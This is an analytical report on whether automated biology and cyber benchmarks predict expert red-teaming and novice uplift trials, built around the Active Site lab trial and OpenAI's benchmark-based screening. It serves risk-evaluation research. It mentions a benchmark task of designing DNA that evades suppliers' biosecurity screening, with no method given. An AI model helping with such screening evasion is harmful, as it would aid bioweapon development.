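# Whether automated benchmark scores predict the results of expert red-teaming and human uplift trials in biology and cyber

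## The automated tests, the human assessments, and how one is used to screen for the other

AI developers and government institutes test new models for dangerous abilities, especially the ability to help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer systems. Most of these tests are automated benchmarks, in which a model works alone through a fixed set of questions or tasks and software or another model marks the answers. Others are human-involved assessments, which include expert red-teaming and uplift trials. In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from a model and judge how useful it is. In an uplift trial, researchers give the same task to people with and without access to a model, then compare what the groups achieve. The difference is the model's uplift.

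Human assessments come closer than benchmarks to measuring what people worry about, which is what someone could do with access to the model. They are also slow, and a large uplift trial takes months. Evaluators therefore decide whether each new model needs a trial largely from its benchmark score. This works if low-scoring models reliably give people little help, but otherwise some dangerous models will be released without a proper assessment.

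### Biology benchmarks

The simplest biology tests measure knowledge. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) lists WMDP among the best-known automated tests for misuse. WMDP uses multiple-choice questions to test security-relevant knowledge in biology, chemistry and cyber. A harmless question in the same style would ask which of four laboratory techniques copies a stretch of DNA. A high score shows that the model knows the material, but not that a person could act on it.

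LAB-Bench gets closer to daily research work. Its more than 2,400 multiple-choice questions cover tasks like searching the literature, reading figures and handling DNA sequences. One part, ProtocolQA, tests troubleshooting. The question-writers plant an error in a laboratory protocol, such as a changed incubation temperature, then describe the bad result and ask what went wrong. Models have nearly saturated parts of LAB-Bench, scoring so close to the maximum that those parts can no longer be used to distinguish strong models from stronger ones. They have passed the human score on its questions about planning DNA cloning experiments, though the benchmark's makers attach caveats to that score.

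Some of this success came from the test's format. In *LABBench2*, Laurent, Bou and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the test with longer protocols, open answers instead of multiple choice, and questions that require the model to find the right paper or file itself. Scores fell by 26 to 46 percentage points, depending on the model and the type of task. So a model can score near the maximum on a benchmark and still struggle with the same kind of work in a more realistic form.

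The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) consists of 322 questions written by PhD-level virologists about practical laboratory work. A typical question describes an experiment that has gone wrong and asks for the likely cause. VCT results prompted much of the alarm about AI and biology in 2025. In a February 2026 post for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, Righetti notes that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But whether a model reaches "expert level" depends on which experts and questions are chosen. Zhang reports that on a different set of questions about tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, which OpenAI used in August 2025, the best models roughly matched experts, scoring within five percentage points of the company's estimate of expert performance.

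*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) replaces questions with agentic tasks, in which a model uses tools over many steps to reach a goal. The model gets a command line and biology software, and a program checks its work. In the harmless example, the model has to write code that makes a laboratory robot join pieces of DNA, and the checks cover whether the code runs and moves the right volumes of the right reagents. In the other two tasks, the model has to design DNA fragments, in one case fragments that would get past DNA suppliers' safety checks.

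To set a human baseline, the team recruited biologists who had at least two years of Python experience and either a PhD or equivalent industry experience. They had up to five hours per task and could not use AI.

| Task | Mean expert score | Highest model score |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment design | 0.33 (12 experts) | 1.00 (Claude Opus 4.6, which refused at least half the samples) |
| Screening evasion | 0.22 (13 experts) | 0.78 (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) |
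| Robot script | 0.20 (9 experts) | 1.00 (Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) |

These models date from early 2026 or before, and developers have released stronger ones since. Two of the three tasks therefore probably no longer distinguish between the strongest models.

The expert scores look very low, and the averages don't show how unevenly they are spread. For fragment design, the mean and percentile ranks that Liu and colleagues report suggest that seven of the twelve experts scored zero, four scored about 0.75 and one got full marks. It is hard to find a very different set of scores that fits. Every model did beat the median expert on every task, which is the paper's headline finding, but on this task the median expert apparently scored zero. Liu and colleagues suspect that their set-up lowered the scores, because experts had to write code for jobs they would normally do with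 a dedicated design tool or by hand. The baseline probably understates what experts can do, by an unknown amount.

GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 refused every sample of the screening-evasion task, so they have no score on it. A refusal isn't evidence that a model lacks the ability, so a developer who wants to measure it needs a version of the model that doesn't refuse.

Liu and colleagues also tested the robot task in a real laboratory. OpenAI's o4-mini-high wrote the scripts, a person passed any error messages back to it, and all three attempts produced the correct DNA, a higher success rate than in simulation. They guess that the model often failed to check its own work in simulation, whereas in the laboratory it received error messages until the script ran. Three attempts is a tiny sample, but in this case the automated score underestimated the model's laboratory performance.

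### Cyber benchmarks

In cyber, the standard automated test is the capture-the-flag task, in which the model has to find a string of text hidden on a deliberately vulnerable system. In a simple task, the string might be stored behind a badly built login page on a practice website. Cybench is a well-known set of these tasks taken from past competitions. Its human baseline is the time the fastest team needed in the competition, so it has no expert percentage score to compare with the model's.

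A capture-the-flag task usually isolates one weakness, while a cyber range is a simulated network where an attack takes many linked steps. The model might start on an office computer at a fictional company and have to reach a particular file on a server several machines away. Evaluators can give partial credit by counting the steps it completes. A model that is good at single exploits but loses track of a long plan scores poorly in this format.

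Top scores are rising quickly here too. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 100% on ExploitBench and 42.4% on ExploitGym, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. ExploitBench can no longer distinguish Astra from a stronger model, though higher scores are still possible on ExploitGym.

### What red-teamers and trial participants do

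In expert red-teaming, a few people who know the field well act as an adversary or an ambitious researcher and try to get as much out of the model as they can. In biology, according to Zhang, they may assess how well the model plans new experiments, whether it can tell high-value ideas from low-value ones, and how good a laboratory assistant it is. The result is mostly their judgement. For example, Anthropic's exercises with Claude Opus 4.6 suggested that the model multiplies a researcher's effort but doesn't produce truly novel insights.

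Expert red-teamers' verdict is informative but hard to compare with a benchmark percentage. There is normally no control group, so the expert has to guess how far someone using the model would have got with a search engine instead. The verdict also depends on which experts took part and what resources they had. However, an exercise without a control group needs far less recruitment than a trial and can finish much sooner.

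An uplift trial measures how much AI helps by comparing people who have it with people who don't, rather than by guessing. Active Site, a research organisation, ran the largest such trial in wet-lab biology so far in this literature. It randomly assigned 153 novices, meaning people with little or no training in the field, to work with either AI models or only the internet. Both groups spent eight weeks on basic laboratory tasks in molecular biology. The trial found no significant effect of AI on the main outcome, which was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. This result surprised many experts.

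The trial ran for eight weeks, but the organisers first had to design and pilot the tasks, get ethics approval and find the participants. Righetti, who helped to run the trial, says it took a team of four more than a year of dedicated work. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. Trials in which people answer questions or write plans at a desk need no laboratory and can be much shorter. Trials with experts look harder to run than trials with novices, because teams of experts are difficult to recruit and success is difficult to define when the task is to invent something new.

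Benchmarks and trials may disagree even when both are done well, because a benchmark measures what the model can do alone, while a trial's results also depend on how skilfully participants use it. Many participants may be slow to learn how to get good help from the model, so a trial could understate what a practised user would achieve. A benchmark could overstate what a novice would achieve, because the novice still has to recognise a correct answer, trust it and carry it out.

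### The screen and its errors

Evaluators can use a benchmark as a screen by setting a cut-off score. Models that score at or above the cut-off are flagged and go on to a human-involved assessment. Here, a model counts as dangerous if a sound human-involved assessment would find material uplift. There are then four possible outcomes, since a model can be dangerous or not and flagged or not.

| | Dangerous | Not dangerous |
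|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | True positive: the assessment finds the uplift | False positive: the assessment costs time and money and finds little |
| **Not flagged** | False negative: the model skips the assessment and the danger goes unnoticed | True negative: the model skips the assessment and nothing is lost |

A false positive is a model that scores high but would give people little dangerous help, and a false negative is one that scores low but would give them a lot. The false-negative rate is the share of dangerous models that the screen fails to flag.

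Lowering the cut-off reduces false negatives but increases false positives. There is a good case for a low cut-off, because an unnecessary trial is less harmful than the release of a dangerous model without proper safeguards. But the extra trials cost money, and a cut-off that flags every model cannot screen any out. Biology benchmarks may be near that point. Righetti points out that companies used to be able to cite below-expert benchmark scores to help rule out risk, and that models now beat experts on most of these benchmarks. An expert-level cut-off on a saturated test will miss very few dangerous models, simply because it flags every strong model for further testing.

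False negatives are also harder to detect than false positives. Researchers discover a false positive when the trial finds nothing, but after a low score, normally nobody runs the trial that could reveal a false negative. To find false negatives before they do harm, researchers have to run human assessments on models that the screen cleared, and a developer in a hurry has little incentive to do so.

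### A screen in use at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks from its models, contains a screen of this type. It distinguishes automated "scalable evaluations" from "deep dives". Each scalable evaluation has an "indicative threshold", a score that OpenAI sets in advance as a sign that the model may have reached a dangerous level of capability. Deep dives gather further evidence to validate the automated results, and they can include expert red-teaming, wet-lab studies and assessments by outside organisations. OpenAI said it emphasised automated tests because models now improve more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and testing has to keep up.

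Every model the framework covers goes through the scalable evaluations before deployment. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders. If the scores stay below their indicative thresholds, the group may conclude that the model lacks the dangerous capability and recommend no further action. It can also conclude that the model has the capability, or ask for a deep dive if it wants more evidence. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

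Under OpenAI's framework, a model has "High" capability in biology if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Only tests with human participants can measure this uplift directly, so the automated scores serve as a proxy for it. OpenAI says it wants evaluations with "high precision and high recall", which roughly means few false positives and few false negatives, but the framework doesn't set a numerical target for either.

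If OpenAI reserves the deep dives for models near or above an indicative threshold, they can expose the screen's false positives but will rarely expose a false negative. A worrying screening result also may not lead to a human trial. With ChatGPT agent, OpenAI activated the safeguards for High biological capability as a precaution, while saying it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice. That seems like a sensible way to handle the risk, but it also removed the need to find out whether the automated tests were right.

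The second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers models under the EU's AI Act, keeps the Preparedness Framework in use beside it. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company would revise the Preparedness Framework to fit more capable models. OpenAI was still basing decisions on the framework the next month, when the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rated Astra as the company's first model to reach "Critical", the level above High, in cybersecurity.

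### How cheap the automated tests are

An outside commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, follows the usual description in calling the scalable evaluations "cheap" and the deep dives rigorous but less frequent. Benchmarks are cheap to run, but building one can cost more than a human trial. Righetti puts the cost of LAB-Bench, a set of multiple-choice questions, at $2.9 million, and that of the Active Site trial, which involved 153 people and eight weeks of laboratory work, at $1.9 million. VCT cost less than either, at an estimated $0.4 million.

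Once LAB-Bench exists, testing another model takes some computing and no new participants, whereas researchers running a trial have to recruit again for next year's models. If developers run LAB-Bench on 50 models, its construction cost would be $58,000 per model; for VCT it would be $8,000. Righetti says that most of a trial's costs are fixed and that adding another model is straightforward once the participants are there, but this only helps with models that exist at the time. Each extra model also requires either more participants or less precise results for each model.

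Saturation eats into the benchmark's advantage. Righetti argues that much of the value of these tests lay in showing that models did *not* beat experts, and that models now pass most of them within months. If LAB-Bench had been useful in this way for only ten models, its construction cost would be $290,000 for each, which starts to look like the cost of a modest trial. (These divisions are illustrations. Nobody has published a count of how many models a typical benchmark serves before it stops being useful for ruling out risk.)

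The human baseline can be a surprisingly small part of an evaluation's cost. Liu and colleagues paid $200 per finished task, so the 34 expert results in the ABC-Bench baseline cost about $6,800 in fees. Claims like "better than experts" strongly influence decisions about safeguards, so it seems worth spending several times that amount to let the experts use their normal tools and get feedback on their early attempts.

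Righetti thinks the main obstacles to more trials are a shortage of people who can run them well and a lack of time, rather than money. A company usually plans to release a model between a few days and a few weeks after training ends, which is too soon for an eight-week trial. Righetti proposes a separate series of trials, perhaps two a year, to help validate the benchmarks that developers run on every model in between. The benchmarks could then miss a dangerous model for some months before a trial caught the mistake. Righetti considers this tolerable if misuse is unlikely and the developer can still tighten the safeguards after release, which it can't do once it has published the model's weights for anyone to download.

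## Laboratory trials with novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, give the full results of the Active Site trial, which found no significant effect of AI on whether novices completed its core tasks. (An LLM is a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT.)

### How the trial worked

The 153 participants came from the Boston area, and most were undergraduates. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques, but about half were studying a biological science, so many already had some background in the subject. Everyone got four hours of training in using AI, and then an independent statistician randomly assigned 77 to the AI group and 76 to the internet group. Over eight weeks they could attend 39 four-hour sessions.

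The trial had five tasks: using a pipette accurately, growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA into a small ring called a plasmid (molecular cloning), producing a harmless virus, and measuring an amount of RNA. Growing cells, cloning and producing the virus formed the "core sequence", which stands in for making a virus from its known genetic sequence. The team kept the tasks separate, however, and used only low-risk materials.

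Participants received a goal for each task and almost nothing else. They had to find a method, choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and do the work without human help. They could try each task as often as time allowed.

The internet group had search engines, YouTube, textbooks and scientific papers, and could read forums but not post on them. The AI group had all of this plus models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. Hong and colleagues chose these models for their scores on ProtocolQA, VCT and a set of cloning questions. The models ran without the safety classifiers that block dangerous biology questions, so those classifiers can't explain the result.

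Participants knew which group they were in, but the people who scored their work did not. Two couriers collected the samples under code names, and staff scored samples from both groups together. The team registered its main outcome before the trial and finalised its analysis before learning who had used AI. It lowered the pass mark for virus production after the trial ended, because it had given participants too little material to reach the original one. The team still did not know who was in which group when it made this change, so the change is unlikely to have favoured either group.

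### Completion and partial progress

Four people in the AI group and five in the internet group completed the core sequence. The AI group had higher success rates on most of the individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

| Task | AI group | Internet group | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 82% | 78% | 0.329 |
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% | 0.752 |
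| Virus production | 18% | 12% | 0.192 |
| RNA measurement | 10% | 7% | 0.290 |
| **Core sequence (cell culture, cloning and virus production)** | **5.2%** | **6.6%** | **0.759** |

The P value of 0.759 means that, if AI made no difference, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to AI about 76% of the time. The completion rate in the AI group was 0.79 times the rate in the internet group, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. So the data are compatible with effects ranging from AI cutting the completion rate by about three-quarters to AI more than doubling it.

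The best evidence of a benefit comes from cell culture, where a real benefit seems likely. Among the 128 participants who met the trial's attendance standard, 79.7% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 62.5% of the internet group (P = 0.025). This result is somewhat weaker than the P value suggests, because the team tested several tasks in two sets of participants without correcting for multiple comparisons. But the AI group also succeeded about six days sooner on average, and its successful participants typically needed three attempts instead of four.

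After seeing how few people had finished the harder tasks, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model, an analysis they hadn't originally planned. Their best estimate was that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4. The 95% credible interval, the range that has a 95% probability of containing the true value under the model, was 0.74 to 2.62. They estimated an 85.5% chance that AI gives any benefit. This analysis makes better use of the data than the completion rate alone, and the most natural reading of it is that AI gives a modest benefit.

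The AI group also got further through the tasks. The team split four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, the share of participants who reached the step was higher in the AI group. The exception was the last step of cloning. (Active Site's own summary gives the count as 16 of 17.) In a separate statistical model, the probability that AI helped people get further was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

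The count of 21 out of 22 is weaker evidence than it seems, because the steps aren't independent. Anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has already passed the first four. Some early steps also required very little, such as reporting that one had started or requesting materials, even the wrong ones. AI apparently helped people get started, which could matter a lot to someone who would otherwise give up on the first day, but it's much less clear how often it helped them finish.

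### The benchmark record of the same models

This generation of models included o3, which beat 94% of virologists on VCT, according to METR. A developer who used expert-level performance as a cut-off would therefore have flagged this generation. Someone who saw only the benchmark scores would probably have expected the AI group to do much better than it did.

The trial was too imprecise to settle whether the screen's result was a false positive. If AI had raised the true completion rate from about 7% to 13%, the trial could easily have produced the same result. Whether such an increase would count as material uplift depends on the threat. An increase that might matter little if three people in the world were trying to make a weapon could matter a great deal if a thousand were.

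The result also applies to a generation of models rather than to o3 in particular. Participants switched freely between models. OpenAI's models produced about 42% of the text, Google's 33% and Anthropic's 26%, and OpenAI's GPT-5 only became available about two weeks before the trial ended. The trial therefore provides one paired result, from models that had all scored well. It can't show how often low-scoring models would turn out to be dangerous, because the team excluded them.

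### Why the high scores didn't carry over

Hong and colleagues suggest that benchmarks like VCT and LAB-Bench measure how well a model answers an expert. Experts write the questions, use the correct technical terms and include the details that matter. A novice may not know which details matter or notice a wrong answer. This explanation is plausible and fits how the AI group's views changed. Between the second and eighth weeks, they became less convinced that AI was helping them, while the internet group became more convinced that it would have helped.

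However, the trial could not test this explanation directly because it had no expert group. The closest evidence is a comparison of participants with more and less prior experience of biology. If using AI well depended mainly on background knowledge, the more experienced participants should have gained more from it. Hong and colleagues found no sign of this for cell culture, the only task with enough successes for the comparison. But nearly all participants were close to the bottom of the experience scale, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much a PhD student would gain.

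Another explanation is that text conveys hands-on skill badly. Judging whether cells look healthy, for example, is easier to learn from a video than from a description. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. (That ranking compares YouTube with each model separately, and the AI group divided its time among several.)

A lack of hands-on skill surely explains some of the failures, but the pattern across tasks counts against it as the main explanation. AI seemed to help most with cell culture, which depends heavily on technique. It didn't raise the success rate at all in cloning, which involves a lot of planning and sequence analysis that a person can do at a computer. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, arguing that biosecurity professionals rely too much on laboratory inexperience as a safeguard,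 because the simplest forms of misuse need only basic skills. The internet group's cell culture results give this view some support, since 55% of these beginners learned to keep human cells alive without a teacher or an AI model.

Participants may also have used the models badly. They sent 23 prompts a day on average, but total use over the trial ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). About 40% never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped the model diagnose it. The true share is probably a little lower, because Claude's logs didn't include uploaded files.

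Hong and colleagues found no significant relationship between success in cell culture and either the amount of text exchanged with AI or the number of images uploaded, though one might expect heavier users to have done better if weak use were the problem. The estimate for text is imprecise, however, and is compatible with heavy use being quite helpful. Heavy users also included both people who were good at getting help and people who kept asking because they were stuck. A test of non-verbal reasoning predicted success better. With both groups taken together, participants who scored one standard deviation higher had almost twice the odds of success.

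### Wrong answers in the cloning task

The last, simpler explanation is that the models often gave bad advice. Hong and colleagues report that the models frequently produced incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials for cloning. The AI group made its first request for materials sooner than the internet group, but was no quicker to request the right ones.

Before the trial, the team expected cloning to show the largest benefit from AI. Its planning simulations assumed that 58.5% of the internet group and 85.5% of the AI group would succeed. The actual figures were 18% and 16%. Participants had to pass cloning to complete the core sequence, so the low success rates on this task were a large part of why the main result was low.

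In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, researchers at the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, published *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* They reviewed the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks to find out what went wrong. They focused on an early part of the cloning task that needs no laboratory skill, in which participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a set of 17.

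The original analysis had made this part look easy. Of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials, it counted 56 as having requested the correct ones, and yet only 12 went on to complete the task. That made it look as if nearly all the failures happened in the laboratory. But many of the 56 had requested several pieces of DNA, of which the correct ones were only a subset. Rodriguez and colleagues checked the notebooks to see which pieces people actually used in their last attempt:

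| AI group in the cloning task | People |
|---|---|
| Assigned to the group | 77 |
| Requested any materials | 60 |
| Used the right pieces of DNA | 33 |
| Also used a suitable method | 29 |
| Completed the task | 12 |

Of the 60 participants, 31 had a plan that could not have worked. Of the other 29, 12 (41%) succeeded. Rodriguez and colleagues call this an upper estimate of the success rate at the hands-on stage, because people who chose the wrong pieces might have failed at that stage even with the right ones.

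As a rough illustration, suppose better advice had given all 60 people a workable plan and 41% of them had succeeded. That would be about 25 people, or 32% of the AI group, compared with 18% of the internet group. This estimate is generous, since the people who planned well were probably more capable in other ways too, but it shows how much of the missing uplift could have come from planning mistakes.

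The obstacle was choosing pieces of DNA, which is done on a computer, so a test of a model working alone could in principle have detected it. No such test could have detected a lack of manual skill. The team had picked these models partly for their scores on cloning questions, but the scores seem to have misled them because those questions were clear and complete, whereas novices asked vague ones and left things out. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the 2025 models did much worse with poor prompts than 2026 models do. An automated benchmark built from the novices' real prompts might therefore have predicted the failure, and it would cost far less than another trial.

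### What the trial could have missed

A result that isn't statistically significant can mean that AI has no effect, or that the trial was too small to detect one. Power is the probability that a trial will find a significant difference if an effect of a given size is real. A trial with 80% power would miss an effect of that size in about 20 of 100 repetitions.

Hong and colleagues assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core sequence, so they needed about 75 people per group to reach their planned 90% power. Outside forecasters predicted lower rates, 12% and 27%, but these were also too high. Only nine people in the whole trial completed the sequence, so one or two lucky participants could noticeably change the result.

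The team then recalculated the power using the internet group's actual completion rate and reported the results for two possible effects, expressed as odds ratios. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so an odds ratio of 2 means that AI doubles the odds.

| True effect of AI on the odds of completion | Completion rate with AI, if 6.6% without | Power |
|---|---|---|
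| Odds ratio of 2 | about 12% | about 36% |
| Odds ratio of 3 | about 17% | about 73% |

If AI had doubled the odds, the trial would have missed the effect almost two times out of three, and if AI had tripled them, about a quarter of the time. The real miss rates may be slightly higher, because with five completions in the internet group, the AI group would have needed 13 to reach significance on the team's test, and a true odds ratio of 3 would produce only about 13 on average. By the standard formula, a trial would need a little over 300 people per group to detect a doubling of the odds with 80% power, about four times as many as Active Site recruited.

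The trial is evidence against very large effects. The team assumed that 40% of the AI group would be able to complete the sequence. That would have been about 31 people, an effect too large to miss. A twofold uplift for the average novice could still fit these results, but a tenfold uplift is very hard to reconcile with them.

The fixed deadline may also have hidden some of the AI's benefit. The AI group was ahead at almost every step when the eight weeks ended, so more of its members might have finished with more time. Participants couldn't study the tasks between sessions, as a determined person would. But extra time would have helped the internet group too, so the gap could have narrowed.

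Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. The participants were ordinary volunteers with a few hours of AI training, and the models they used are now well over a year old. The trial is good evidence of what an average beginner could do with AI in the summer of 2025, but weaker evidence of what a talented and patient beginner could do today.

### The Los Alamos pilot

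Earlier hands-on studies were far smaller. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) recruited ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had no laboratory experience. Five had OpenAI's o1 and the internet, and the other five had only the internet. Over three days, each person tried to get harmless bacteria to produce a particular protein. The researchers then tested the samples for that protein.

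On the first attempt, three of the five people in the AI group completed the task, compared with one of the five in the internet group. If AI had no effect, chance would still produce a gap at least this large in AI's favour about 26% of the time. With one success in the internet group, the difference would have been statistically significant only if all five people in the AI group had succeeded.

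After a second attempt, four of the five people with AI had succeeded. The paper reports a final figure of three of five for the internet group, but it describes only two successes, one on each attempt. The discrepancy changes that group's success rate by 20 percentage points.

The researchers also helped people who got stuck, which makes it harder to tell what AI contributed. Romero-Severson and colleagues say that the pilot lacked the statistical power to give significant results, and they argue that studies like this should focus on how AI helps or hinders people. The pilot did produce useful observations of this kind. In early try-outs, a version of ChatGPT that could handle video and audio repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button that the equipment didn't have. The o1 model seemed to avoid this mistake, but participants complained that its long answers slowed them down. A benchmark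 that grades only correctness would give o1 full credit for a correct answer even if a beginner had no time to read it.

### A robot in place of the novice

Unlike the Active Site trial, the robot experiments of Liu and colleagues involved no novices. Scripts written by o4-mini-high assembled DNA correctly three times out of three. Participants in the Active Site trial also had access to o4-mini, so a stronger model alone doesn't explain the different outcomes.

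The robot handled materials more steadily than a novice can, and the model also had much better information than a novice would. A human assistant gave it the manufacturer's instructions and photographs of the robot's work surface, and told it where each ingredient was. When a script failed, the model consistently fixed the problem in one revision after it was given the error message. A novice whose experiment fails usually gets no such message, and may just find an empty dish the next morning with a dozen possible causes.

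The experiment was also easier because Liu and colleagues used a commercial kit with the DNA already chosen, so the model skipped a step that many people in the Active Site trial failed at. Three successes in three attempts are compatible with a true success rate as low as 37%. The experiments show that a model that scores well on writing robot scripts can also succeed with real equipment. They don't measure uplift, because nobody attempted the same job without AI.

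### Newer models

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial in which novices used 2026 models, so the best available evidence is indirect. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back in the cloning task, and they expect future trials to find more uplift. That seems right, at least for cloning, but even with better advice, novices would still have to do the hands-on work, where 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan failed.

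Developers are also building automated tests that look more like everyday laboratory work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (November 2026) introduces BioBasicsBench, a set of 100 tasks in which a model has to interpret raw experimental data. These tasks are closer to what the novices needed than polished exam questions are. But the model still works alone, so a high score would not show whether a beginner could describe the problem to it and act on the answer.

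Active Site says it intends to repeat its trial as models improve. The next trial should be easier to plan because the first established how often novices succeed without AI, which experts had disagreed about. Righetti gives an uplift of 15 percentage points as an example of a result that would now be easier to interpret. On the core sequence, that would mean a rise from about 7% to 22%, which a trial the size of the first would probably detect.

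## Biology trials done at a desk: questions, designs and plans

Beginners can fail in a laboratory because of an unsteady hand or a contaminated dish, even when a model has given them good advice. Trials done at a desk avoid these problems because participants answer questions, write code or draw up plans, and researchers mark the written work. If benchmark scores predict human results at all, they should do so in these trials, because researchers can give participants the same questions they give the models.

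### The same questions for models, novices and experts

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested models alone, novices with models, and novices with only the internet on eight benchmarks. ("In silico" means on a computer.) For four of the benchmarks, they also had scores from experts who worked without AI.

VCT, LAB-Bench and ABC-Bench were among the eight. The Human Pathogen and Molecular Biology Capabilities Tests use the same format as VCT, in which the test-taker must pick every true statement from a list. Humanity's Last Exam is a collection of very hard academic questions, and World Class Biology asks for short written answers. Long-form virology is a six-part design exercise that could take up to 13 hours.

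Ten people, most with backgrounds in subjects like English, film or psychology, did the written and multiple-choice tasks over two months. They alternated between working with and without models, so each person served as their own comparison. Another 47 people, who had a background in science or engineering and could program in Python, did ABC-Bench and long-form virology. They usually did one task each, either with or without models. All 57 described themselves as biology novices, but some had experience evaluating AI models, so they probably wrote better prompts than most novices would.

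With models, novices had 4.16 times the odds of answering correctly (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The paper's abstract describes this as "4.16× more accurate", but the figure is a ratio of odds, not accuracy. Adjusted accuracy rose roughly 3.5-fold, from about 5% to just over 17%, which is still a large effect.

| Benchmark | Novices without models | Novices with models | Best model alone | Experts |
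|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 0.051 | 0.277 | – | 0.222 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 0.104 | 0.413 | – (average model: 0.411) | 0.310 |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | – | 0.253 | 0.492 | 0.325 |
| LAB-Bench | – | 0.422 | 0.605 | – |
| Humanity's Last Exam | – | 0.278 | 0.211 (average model: 0.107) | – |
| ABC-Bench, fragment design | 0.167 | 0.778 | – | – |
| Long-form virology | 0.582 | 0.534 | – | – |

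(A dash marks a score that Zhang and colleagues plot without a number or didn't collect.)

Novices did better with models on every benchmark except long-form virology and one part of ABC-Bench, the screening-evasion task, where they scored zero with or without models. Help from 2025 models apparently wasn't enough for a novice on this task, which is one of the closest to real misuse.

An expert-level cut-off would have flagged the models in this study, which belong to the same generation as those in the Active Site trial. The desk results suggest that flagging them would have been right. The laboratory results showed no significant effect, which leaves open whether the flag would have been a false positive. Whether a benchmark predicts the human result therefore depends heavily on whether that result comes from desk work or the laboratory.

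The results of desk trials are also unusually easy for a benchmark to predict. Participants were given clear, complete questions, and about 80% of those with models asked for direct answers to key questions. Someone who pastes in a question and copies out the reply is mostly repeating the benchmark. In the Active Site cloning task, by contrast, novices had to work out what to ask.

Novices with models outscored experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores, but they also had more time. They had up to 90 minutes per question on the comparable tests, while the experts had 15 to 30. Their lead on VCT was also small, at about three questions in 60. Novices without models scored very low, perhaps partly because some gave up early on virology questions they had little hope of answering. Most of the people who did the written tasks earned an hourly wage with no bonus for right answers,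 and they could stop when they felt they had made no progress.

### Where the model's own score misleads

Three rows of the table allow a direct comparison between the best model alone and novices using models. The novices scored about half as high as the model on molecular biology, about 70% as high on LAB-Bench, and about 30% higher on Humanity's Last Exam. The model's score was therefore too high as a forecast of the novices' scores on the first two tests and too low on the third.

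In molecular biology, the best model comfortably beat the experts on the benchmark, but novices with models did worse than the experts. A developer who inferred from the benchmark score that this model turns a novice into an expert would have been wrong. Flagging the model would still have been reasonable, because novices did better with models than without them.

A score that is too low is more worrying because it could produce a false negative. But the evidence from Humanity's Last Exam is flimsy. The study used only 18 of its questions, with one participant per question. The participants' score of 0.278 corresponds to five right answers, and the best model's 0.211 to about four. Zhang and colleagues also stopped collecting data on this benchmark early because a few participants found some of the questions online in full. A difference of about one right answer is very weak evidence for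 their suggestion that people add particular value on open-ended questions, though it may be true.

A better reason to think that a benchmark could understate what people achieve is that people can keep working on their answers, while a model may answer each question only once. On most benchmarks, novices with models improved their answers over the session, while those without models hardly improved.

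The order of the benchmarks also changed. The best model working alone scored highest on LAB-Bench, then molecular biology, then Humanity's Last Exam. Novices with models also did best on LAB-Bench, but they did slightly better on Humanity's Last Exam than on molecular biology. That swap depends on a difference of 0.025, so it could easily be noise. LAB-Bench may have ranked first both times partly because each of its questions has a single right answer, which makes a lucky guess much more likely.

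A developer who screens models with a benchmark needs to know whether a model that scores 0.5 gives people more help than one that scores 0.3, rather than how the benchmarks rank. The study by Zhang and colleagues can't show this, because participants switched freely between models. Gemini 2.5 Pro handled about a third of the messages, and only 11% of participants used Claude Opus 4, which came out halfway through the study. Researchers would have to give each participant a single model and assign stronger and weaker models to different groups.

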